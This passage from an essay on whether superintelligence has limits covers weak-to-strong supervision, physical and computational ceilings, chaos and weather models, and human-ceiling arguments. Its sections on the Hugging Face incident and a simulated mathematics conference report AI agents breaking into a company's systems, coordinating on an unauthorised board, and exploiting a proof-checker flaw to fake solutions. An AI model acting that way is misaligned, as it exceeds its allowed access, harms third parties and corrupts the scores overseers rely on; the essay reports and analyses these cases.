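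Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the best true scores closely. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to M or its square root clearly did not.

This is the best evidence that people's scores can limit what training achieves. But the limit is on improvement over the starting model, so the final level also depends on how good that model was. The standard deviation measures the spread of possible answers, so a gain of five standard deviations means finding roughly the best answer in several million. The theory also assumes that knowing the quality of one answer doesn't help in judging another, but a good judge of essays can apply what they learned from one essay to the next. Nor does the theory cover rewards that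 come from a proof checker or a working machine.

### Can a weak supervisor train a stronger learner?

A judge whose errors eventually mislead a learner may still help it surpass the judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this directly at OpenAI. Nobody had a broadly superhuman model for people to supervise, so they had small models supervise large ones. Their method has three steps:

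1. Train a small model on correct answers for some task, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train a large model on those labels, errors included. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

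Suppose the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels scores 90%. Training on the small model's labels recovers 15 of the 30 points between 60% and 90%, so the PGR is 50%. If the large model could never outscore the small model that labeled its training data, the PGR would never rise above zero.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. In nearly every case the student outperformed its supervisor, but by very different amounts:

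| Task | PGR from ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 yes-or-no language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Raised the PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% across some small gaps | Raised the PGR, most of all for larger students |
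| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The remedy for the language tasks was an extra training term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. For chess, the small model taught a slightly larger one, which taught the next larger one, and so on up to the largest. For chatbot answers, the student first learned to predict the text of the answers without seeing which ones people preferred.

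A student can outperform its supervisor because it already knows a lot from pretraining. It mainly learns from the labels which task to do, and many of the supervisor's mistakes are hard to imitate. Larger students copied fewer of these mistakes than smaller ones. But a student trained on unlimited labels until it fitted them perfectly would reproduce every error, and its PGR would fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this where the gap between supervisor and student was wide. Performance on the preference task often started to decline before the student had been through the labels once.

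The experiment may overstate how well weak supervision works, for two reasons. First, future models trained on human writing may predict a human judge's answers very well, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors. Second, the students' pretraining text probably included examples of people doing similar tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman performance on most tasks. A smaller test with images partly addresses the second concern, because the student had learned from unlabeled pictures and still did much better than the older image classifier that supervised it.

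*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical account. For one class of problems, and under certain assumptions, it proves that the student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement

A student that always agrees with its teacher therefore gains nothing. For classification tasks, the paper attributes the main limits to the weak model's quality and the training objective, and it advises against training too long on weak labels.

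So a stronger student can surpass a weaker supervisor, but weak supervision can still leave much of the student's ability unused. This problem was worst on the human-preference task, which matters most for training chatbots. The experiments also concern knowledge the student already had, so they don't show that a weak supervisor could train a student to do something for which pretraining had given it no basis.

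### The Evaluation Problem

Genewein and colleagues describe a broader difficulty, which they call the Evaluation Problem. To keep improving general ability beyond the human level, developers need fast, detailed and reliable scores, and nobody knows how to produce them. Human solutions no longer provide a standard at that level, and human judges are too slow. Ord points out that some recent models of AI progress avoid the "extremely thorny issues" of measuring intelligence by tracking efficiency instead. Developers who want to train for general intelligence can't avoid those issues so easily.

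One possible solution is to automate the tests, for example by having systems compete or set problems for each other. A contest can rank players far above any human, as it does in Go. But an amateur's win against KataGo showed that a highly ranked system can still have a serious weakness, and nobody knows which finite set of contests would measure general ability. Another is to use an open-ended goal that only a generally intelligent system could make progress on, such as scientific discovery. But discoveries are rare and slow to confirm, so training would have little feedback.

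If neither approach works, Genewein and colleagues expect that progress could stall, or that systems could get better at exploiting faults in their tests. Human judgement would then limit both what machines could do and what people could trust them to do. The limit would vary between fields, because some superhuman achievements are easier to recognise than others. Engineers could measure the output of a fusion reactor that no human could have designed, but it might take decades to find out whether a new constitution was wise.

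Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once models could deliberately manipulate the score. They thought the models in their own experiments were too weak to do this. Two cases from 2026 suggest that models can now do it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done, and published their findings in August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised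 board, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. It inferred this aim from what they wrote and did, but noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Still, the behaviour makes sense for systems trained to raise scores, because knowing how a scorer works helps with almost any test.

The scorer didn't limit what these agents could do, since they attacked a real company, which nobody had asked them to do. It failed to control them, and it would also have failed as a measurement if they had used what they learned to get higher scores.

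### A simulated mathematics conference

Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a milder case. As tbreak reports, they asked 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, and a simple program checked the proofs. The agents took part in a simulated conference and shared a library of accepted proofs.

When the problems became difficult, one agent found a fault in the checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Other agents learned the method from the library, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that 9% of the agents ignored the rules outright, 5% refused at first but cheated later, 24% objected, and 62% never noticed.

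The fault inflated the score and also cut short legitimate work, because the agents that hadn't noticed it were still working on real proofs when the open problems ran out. This was a weakness in one simple checker, and the stricter test that Adamczewski and Bloom used for the Erdős problems guards against this trick.

The agents objected without any prompting from people. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes one that filed formal bug reports and wrote in its journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers dealt with the problem. Paglieri and his colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to penalise it or alert the experimenters. This offers some hope for the Evaluation Problem, because AI monitors might catch faults that a test's designers didn't anticipate.

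However, monitors that are copies of one model are likely to miss the same faults. The agents that cheated after first refusing also show that those around a monitor can change its behaviour.

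## What do physics and mathematics put out of reach?

A system with plenty of data, a sound objective and a reliable verifier would still have to run on a physical machine. Physics limits how fast such a machine can compute and how much it can store, and mathematics limits which problems any computation can solve. How much these limits matter depends on how far they are beyond what the human brain can do.

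### Computing power compared with the brain

Engineers measure computing power in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) a machine performs each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does. His main method counts signals across synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and he thinks each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, which makes about 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to model each signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

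Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 floating-point operations per second is enough to match the human brain, and gives a probability below 10% that more than 10^21 is needed. Other methods are rougher. Scaling up from models of the retina gives 10^12 to 10^20, depending on the model. He also warns that these figures aren't minimums. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but a better design might use fewer.

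Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. Newer chips are a few times faster, but the H100 remains a common unit of computing power. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Tennessee, would be equivalent to 1.1 million H100s from July 2026, which made it the largest in the world by that measure.

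| FLOP/s assumed for one brain | Brains per H100 | Brains in Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 100 | 110 million |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1.1 million |
| 10^17 | 0.01 | 11,000 |
| 10^21 | 0.000001 | 1 |

The figure for the brain is far more uncertain than the figure for the data centre, but even under the table's most demanding assumption, one data centre already matches one brain.

Brains still compare well with machines on energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of the computing hardware at Colossus 2, the second-largest site in the ranking, at 946 megawatts. Such estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That much power would run 47 million brains. If a brain's computing is equivalent to 10^15 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 uses about 43 times as much energy as brains would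 for the same computing. If the figure is only 10^13 FLOP/s, Colossus 2 is already about twice as efficient as a brain.

Colossus 2 doesn't do the work of a million people, so either the brain does much more computing than Carlsmith's middle estimate, or today's software makes poor use of the hardware. Carlsmith stresses that the right software may be very hard to create, and that training a system takes much more computing than running it.

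### The physical ceilings

**Energy.** Landauer's principle sets the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so 20 watts allows about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. Carlsmith uses the same principle to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. If each operation erases at least one bit, a 20-watt brain can perform at most about 7 × 10^21 operations a second.

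Chips are far from this limit. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so each operation uses 7 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase about 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Even if an operation had to erase a thousand bits (an illustrative figure), the energy per operation could still fall more than 200,000-fold. The limit also applies only to erasing bits, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work in reversible steps that erase nothing. However, such a machine saves energy only by running slowly, and it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors.

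**Speed.** Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics and relativity. A system of mass m can process at most

mc²/h bits per second

where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. That is about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram. A machine with the mass of a brain could therefore run some 10^35 times faster than Carlsmith's middle estimate, if one counts a bit as an operation. Nobody expects to build anything close to this, since the machine would have to put all the energy locked up in its mass to work at computing.

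**Memory.** The Bekenstein bound limits the information that fits in a sphere of radius R containing energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For a brain-sized object of 1.4 kilograms and 7 centimetres radius, this comes to about 2.5 × 10^42 bits. If each of 10^15 synapses stored ten bits, a real brain would hold 10^16.

**Signal delay.** No signal travels faster than light, and this limit matters much sooner than the other three. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses a 15-centimetre brain in about 1.5 milliseconds. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could send a signal from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

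But suppose the machine also thinks faster. To keep its parts as closely in step with one another as a brain's are, it must shrink in proportion:

width × speed-up ≤ 450 km

At a thousand times human speed, the machine can be up to 450 metres wide, about the size of a large data centre. At the million-fold speed that Bostrom's comparison of neurons suggests, it can be only 45 centimetres wide. So a single tightly connected mind can't be both very large and very fast. Its designers could split it into many fast units that seldom need to exchange data, but it would then be more like an organisation than a single thinker, and would suit only work that can be divided easily.

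Genewein and colleagues list these physical limits and point out that we can't tell from them whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. But the human brain is not close to any of these limits, so physics gives no reason to expect machines to stop at our level.

### Limits that engineers will meet first

Designers face the limits of silicon long before Bremermann's limit. A transistor can't be smaller than a few atoms, and since about 2005 engineers have been unable to keep lowering the voltage as they shrink transistors, so heat has become a major constraint. *Limits of Superintelligence*, a 2016 essay, concluded that Moore's law was probably over and that, apart from better software, the machine intelligence available per joule was now fixed. It argued that a superintelligence would therefore need control of mining and manufacturing, and might end up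 as a huge solar-powered facility on the dwarf planet Ceres. The essay was too pessimistic about chips. Nvidia's H100 does about four times as much arithmetic per joule as its V100 from 2017. But the essay was right that progress would come to depend heavily on industrial output.

Moving data often takes longer than calculating with it. For each fragment of a word that a language model writes, the chip has to read the model's adjustable numbers from memory. An H100 chip reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. If a model has 70 billion numbers at one byte each, reading them takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one fragment takes about 0.14. With a single user, the chip would spend over 99% of its time waiting for data. Operators therefore serve many users together, so that each pass through memory produces a fragment for everyone. This produces more text in total but doesn't speed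 up any single chain of thought. Spreading the model over many chips does, until the delay in passing signals between them becomes the limit.

Energy supply is the most visible near-term limit. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres that can draw a combined 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling, although they typically use 60–80% of their capacity. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so these sites could take a little under 0.6% of it. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Without more efficient chips, a one-gigawatt site growing at that pace would, after about seven years, need all the electricity the world now generates. Growth at single sites must therefore slow unless efficiency improves much faster than it has so far.

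### Questions that no program can answer

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone had written such a program and called it H. We could then write another program, D, which takes any program as its input and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether the program would stop if given its own code as input.
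2. If H's answer is yes, D runs forever. If the answer is no, D stops.

When D is given its own code as input, D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

Kurt Gödel had published a related result in 1931. Any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, leaves some true statements about whole numbers unprovable. A mathematician can add axioms, but the enlarged set will leave other true statements unprovable.

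Some philosophers have argued that these results limit machines but not people, because a person can see that Gödel's unprovable statement is true. But the statement is true only if the axioms are consistent, and people can't in general be sure of that either. Genewein and colleagues mention Roger Penrose's proposal that understanding consciousness may require new physics, possibly of a kind that no computer can simulate. If he were right, brains might escape limits that apply to computers, but nobody has found such physics.

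A machine could be vastly better than people at mathematics and still have questions it could never answer. The theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but they allow success in particular cases, and programmers prove every day that particular programs stop.

### Problems that take too long

Many problems are solvable in principle but not in the time available. Chess offers a simple illustration. With about 35 legal moves a turn, a program that looks d moves ahead, counting moves by either side, has to examine about 35^d sequences. If it gets a million times more computing power, the extra depth is:

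log(1,000,000) / log(35) = 6 / 1.54 ≈ 3.9

So a million times more brute-force search looks only about four moves further ahead. A billion times more adds just under six.

Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails on nearly all realistic problems, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. When AlphaZero beat Stockfish, it examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It won with less search because its network was better at choosing which moves to examine. The logarithm therefore limits a machine that only gets faster, but one that also learns where to search can do much better.

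Some problems grow too fast for even a planet-sized computer to search exhaustively. In Ashby's example, a solution has 1,000 components with 100 possibilities for each, which gives 10^2,000 combinations. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit for the age of the Earth, would process about 10^92 bits. If such a problem has no structure to exploit, no intelligence will solve it except by luck.

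Most problems that people care about have structure. A delivery driver with 60 stops has more than 10^79 possible routes, yet in 2006 researchers proved that they had found the shortest route through 85,900 points. Their program used geometry to discard nearly all the alternatives without examining them. Complexity theory mostly concerns the worst case, and Genewein and colleagues observe that good approximate answers often require far less computation than the worst case suggests.

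Many of these barriers are also unproven. Computer scientists have shown that some problems take exponential time, such as chess generalised to boards of any size. But they don't know whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. This question is known as P versus NP, and nearly all experts expect the answer to be no. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results from 2026 includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, which says that a standard logic puzzle needs exponentially growing time in the worst case. A correct refutation would be a major surprise, though it would not make such puzzles easy.

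### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, show that every learning or search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, and that none beats guessing. At first this looks like a proof that general intelligence is impossible.

Suppose a learner has seen the sun rise on Monday and Tuesday and has to predict whether it will rise on Wednesday. There are eight possible histories of sunrise or no sunrise over the three days, and two fit what the learner has seen, one with a sunrise on Wednesday and one without. If all eight are equally likely, every method of prediction is right half the time.

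That average assumes that all histories are equally likely, and almost all of the possible worlds in it have no pattern. Fewer than one in a million strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 20 bits without losing information, because there are too few shorter strings to represent them all. But a computer can usually shorten an ordinary photograph by millions of bits. Our world follows laws that hold from one day to the next, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a learner that expects such regularities will do better on a huge range of tasks than one that doesn't.

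The theorems do rule out a learner with no assumptions. People get their assumptions from evolution and upbringing, and a machine has to get its own from its design or its data. A machine that did better than people in our world would do worse in some other possible worlds, but it would only have to work in ours.

### The best possible learner

AIXI, the incomputable agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, replaces the assumption that all worlds are equally likely with a preference for simple ones. Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, designed it. In outline, the agent does the following:

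1. It considers every computable environment that could be producing its observations.
2. It gives each one the same starting weight as in the Legg-Hutter score, about 2^(−K) for an environment with a K-bit program.
3. As observations arrive, it raises the weight of environments that predicted them well and lowers the weight of the others.
4. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the whole weighted collection. Exploration needs no separate rule, because an action that reveals something useful raises the reward it can expect later.

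The learning part, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, comes with a remarkable guarantee. Suppose we score its predictions with the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. Because the true environment starts with a weight of about 2^(−K), the mixture always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true law gives them. Taking logarithms:

penalty of the mixture ≤ penalty of the true law + K

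Suppose a 1,000-bit program describes the world's laws. However long the learner observes, its total penalty will exceed that of someone who knew the laws from the start by at most about 1,000 bits, which is less information than a few pages of text hold.

Genewein and colleagues specify that this upper bound holds for the weighted average over all environments. A specialist can do better in a single environment, and a fair comparison has to give AIXI the same training data as the specialist. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. Changing the language changes K by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could matter when data are scarce.

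Turing's theorem rules out building AIXI as a working machine. To weigh the possible programs, AIXI must determine which ones would produce its observations. Some programs run forever without producing any more output, and no procedure can identify all of them. A real computer can run more programs for longer, and its estimates will approach the right values from below, but it can't determine how far off they still are. Brute-force search is also impractically slow. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, so a million times more computing extends the search to programs only 20 bits longer, which is less than three characters of text.

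AIXI also can't represent itself, because it is uncomputable and considers only computable environments. A recent extension of the theory deals with this by placing the agent inside the world it reasons about. Genewein and colleagues see pretraining as a practical approximation to Solomonoff's method, because both look for short descriptions of large amounts of data. They take this as some support for pushing present methods further, but admit the argument is incomplete. The gap between AIXI and people is also hard to measure, but the guarantee shows that learning from a small amount of data is mathematically possible if the laws behind the data are simple and computation is unlimited.

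### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is off by δ₀, the error after time t is roughly:

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

The number λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ, the forecast horizon is:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

In a chaotic system, how far ahead a forecaster can predict grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If errors double every day, measuring ten times more precisely adds 3.3 days to the forecast, and measuring a million times more precisely adds 20. Greater intelligence could give the forecaster a better model, but it can't supply precision that the measurements lack. How much this limits prediction depends on how quickly errors grow. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but errors in them take millions of years to double,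 so astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead.

Better starting data extends weather forecasts by even less than a logarithmic rule would imply. *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather* reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions of 12 real cases in steps, from today's level to a thousandth of it. If errors doubled daily, the full reduction would have extended the forecast by ten days. The estimated gain was only four or five days, and nearly all of it came from the first 90% of the reduction.

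The meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in 1969 why this might happen. Errors in small eddies spread to larger ones, and small eddies change faster. In one standard theory of turbulence, each halving of an eddy's size multiplies the time for errors to spread to the next size up by about 0.63. The total time for a tiny error to reach the largest weather systems is then proportional to:

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … ≈ 2.7

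The sum stays finite however many terms we add. If the largest step takes five days (an illustrative figure), even an almost perfect measurement gives less than 14 days of warning. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect. It is one of the main arguments for the common belief that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead.

### What machine-learning weather models show

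Since 2022, neural networks trained on about 40 years of past weather have overtaken the best physics-based models on many standard measures of accuracy for forecasts of up to ten days. They also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026). These models let researchers test the two-week limit in new ways.

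*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) is the boldest challenge to the limit. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather. They then repeatedly made small adjustments to the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer to the real outcome. These adjustments, about as large as the usual errors in such data, cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every forecast. In a smaller set of longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days.

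Vonich and Hakim argue that such starting conditions couldn't exist if small-scale errors wiped out all forecasting skill within two weeks. But the method uses the later weather to choose the starting conditions, and some of the adjustments may compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the data. To check this, they gave the same starting conditions to a different model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather. At four days, the error fell by 62% in GraphCast but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair to the method because Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data. Still, a good share of the improvement seems to be specific to GraphCast rather than evidence of how predictable the atmosphere is.

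What these models reveal about chaos is also open to doubt. When researchers make tiny changes to the starting conditions, the usual AI models don't show the very rapid early growth of errors seen in physics-based models. Vonich and Hakim suggest that this may not be a defect, since large-scale weather may depend only weakly on small-scale errors. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues traced the difference to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Errors in the one-hour version grew much more like those in physics-based models, but its forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

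The same thing happened in a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but predicted the slow variables about seven times less accurately than networks trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals. All the networks had the same design, so the training data must explain the difference. On this account, AI models forecast well because they learn the average effect of small motions on large ones without tracking the small ones, whose errors grow fastest.

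Chen and colleagues tested four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. They conclude that such models still struggle to show the rapid early growth in the spread between forecasts, although their evidence comes from a single starting date. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the four began with so much spread that it could not grow further. The clearest failure was NeuralGCM, whose spread began at less than a tenth of the expected level and never reached it.

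The success of these models is also a reason for caution about claims of impossibility. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting from past weather alone would take 10^30 years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the records for a nearly identical day and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks needed only 40 years of records because they learn general rules for how weather changes and can apply what they learn in one region to another.

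The two-week limit has a firmer basis than that estimate, but it hasn't been proved for the real atmosphere. Results from 2025 give some reason to think it is too low for large-scale patterns. To forecast beyond it in practice, forecasters would have to find the right starting conditions from observations made before the forecast begins, and Vonich and Hakim don't yet have a way to do that.

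## Are people already close to the ceiling?

In a chaotic system such as the weather, greater intelligence soon stops improving forecasts because the measurements are not good enough. If most tasks people care about had a limit like this, and people were already near it, machines could overtake us and still be only slightly better. Several writers believe something close to this, though for very different reasons.

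### Chollet's ball

In posts from March 2026, François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests of reasoning, describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, meaning roughly how much skill a system gets out of a given amount of experience. He argues that this ratio has a best possible value, so people are wrong to think intelligence can grow without limit, as height can. He compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where "at some point it's already pretty damn spherical", though he accepts that clever people have not quite reached that point. The economist Noah Smith quotes the posts at length in his newsletter, Noahpinion.

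The theory of ideal learning supports Chollet's claim that a bound exists, but it doesn't establish how close people are to it. People learn a language or a board game from far less data than current machines need, so they score higher on Chollet's ratio, but they could still be far from the best possible learner.

Even if Chollet is right about people, what a system can do depends on more than the ratio. Suppose people learn 90% as efficiently as any learner could. No machine could then get more than about 1.1 times as much out of the same experience, but a machine with a thousand times more experience could still learn far more than any person. Chollet agrees that machines will have faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he argues that people can get most of these advantages from external tools. That is partly an empirical claim, and the evidence on persuasion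 below counts against it.

His bound also applies to one learner at a time, so it doesn't limit what millions of copies of an AI could do together. Smith compares the ability to run more copies to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city.

In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith conjectures that people may be near the maximum at a few things they specialise in: finding patterns in sparse data, turning those patterns into judgement, and communicating them. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch. AI may surpass Tao at mathematics but never give much better advice than he would about lunch.

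This may be true of lunch, but the example mixes up two limits, how well the adviser reasons and how much the adviser knows about the diner. A restaurant recommendation depends heavily on the second. A friend who has eaten with you for ten years will give better advice than an equally intelligent stranger, so advice from strangers is not at the ceiling, even if strangers reason perfectly.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

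The physicist David Deutsch thinks there is no higher kind of intelligence for machines to reach. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes his response to the astronomer Martin Rees in *The Beginning of Infinity*. Rees had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. In his view, people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. He thinks an artificial general intelligence would be one too, and that its hardware could give it an advantage only in speed and memory.

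*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) objects that Deutsch confuses what a system could do in principle with how well it performs. Given unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1985 could run any program that a modern data centre can, but nobody would call them equally capable.

Someone who read one line of the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis every two seconds, for eight hours a day, would need more than three years to finish it, and would then have to remember how the parts fit together. The proof is within human reach in Deutsch's sense, but that person couldn't compete with a machine that could use all of it in an afternoon to prove something else.

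People can also follow every step of a process without understanding it. A comment on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of a kindergartner, who could learn the simple symbol manipulations from which any computation can be built. The child could then perform any computation without knowing what it was for. To show that people can understand everything, Deutsch also needs to show that every explanation can be divided into pieces small enough for a human mind to grasp and connect. The history of science gives this some support, since later generations often find short explanations of results that were once very hard, but nobody has shown that it is true of every explanation.

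According to *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence*, Deutsch defends his view by arguing that people could augment themselves. They might, but they would then need the added hardware to keep up with the machine, and people as they are now would still be behind.

### Kelly's many dimensions

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and can't be ranked on a single ladder with insects at the bottom and people near the top. He therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He also asked why anyone assumes that the limit of intelligence is far above us, when it might be only a short way up.

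In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a similar view with newer examples in mind. They expect AI to be superhuman in some fields and subhuman in others, and sometimes to mix, within a single field, brilliant insights with errors that few people would make.

If they are right, nobody can give one number for how far a machine exceeds people. But a machine could still be ahead on every dimension. If one decathlete beats another in all ten events, we know who did better without a scoring formula.

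Kelly's better argument is that designers face trade-offs and cannot optimise everything at once. This is true when resources are fixed. A human brain has to run on 20 watts and fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal, so improving it at one thing may well make it worse at another. A data centre can use millions of times more power, and it can store a separate specialist for each kind of work and run whichever one is needed. Kelly's argument is a good reason to compare machines with people one task at a time, but it doesn't limit how well a machine could do any of those tasks.

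### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most testable version of the case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that machines have far surpassed people at chess, but think human limitations matter that much in few real tasks. In many others, they say, most of the remaining error is irreducible, meaning that no predictor could remove it, because the available information doesn't determine the outcome. They think people are already close to the lowest possible error in these tasks. In slides for a talk on the same work, Narayanan separates limits on computation from limits on knowledge and limits intrinsic to the task.

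The standard way of scoring forecasts makes their idea precise. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Let q be the probability of the event given all the available information, and p the forecaster's estimate. The expected score is then:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster can reduce only the second term. Suppose a candidate really has a 60% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.24. Someone who says 70% expects 0.25, as does someone who says 50% about everything. In a race this close, perfect judgement improves the expected score by only 0.01 over either of them.

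A small difference in score can still be worth a lot. If a contract that pays $1 when the candidate wins costs 50 cents, a forecaster who knows the true chance is 60% makes an average profit of 20% per purchase. How much error is irreducible depends on the information available. A forecaster with a private survey of every voter would have much less irreducible error than one with only the published polls.

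Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

### Chess

Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, in 2014, is the highest any person has achieved. Lists that rate chess programs put the strongest, Stockfish, at roughly 3650. If the two ratings were directly comparable, the gap of nearly 800 Elo points would mean expected odds of more than 80 to 1 in Stockfish's favor. But the lists rate programs mostly by their games against each other, and the best human players hardly ever play serious games against programs, so the two scales are only loosely connected.

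Nobody knows how far these programs are from perfect play. Most experts think chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, and the results of strong programs fit this. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 84% of their games, and modern programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer championships give them unbalanced openings to get fewer draws. Once a program almost never loses, it can improve mainly by winning more often against opponents who make mistakes.

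The computer scientist Kenneth Regan estimated that perfect chess play would have a rating of about 3,600, by extrapolating the errors of human players down to zero. Programs have since passed that number on rating lists for chess programs. Since nothing can play better than perfectly, either the estimate was too low or those lists use a different scale from human ratings.

Handicaps avoid this problem by measuring the gap in chess pieces. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, when a machine first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans back ahead. Programs can now give up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns. Progress towards the third pawn has been a little slower than towards the first two, which may or may not mean that a plateau is near. Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay, asked Claude Fable how large the advantage over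 grandmasters would finally be. It estimated three to five pawns, but he could not follow its reasons.

So the best human players were still well short of perfect play after centuries of study. But if Fable's rough guess is right, today's programs may already have closed at least half the gap between grandmasters and perfect play.

### Forecasting

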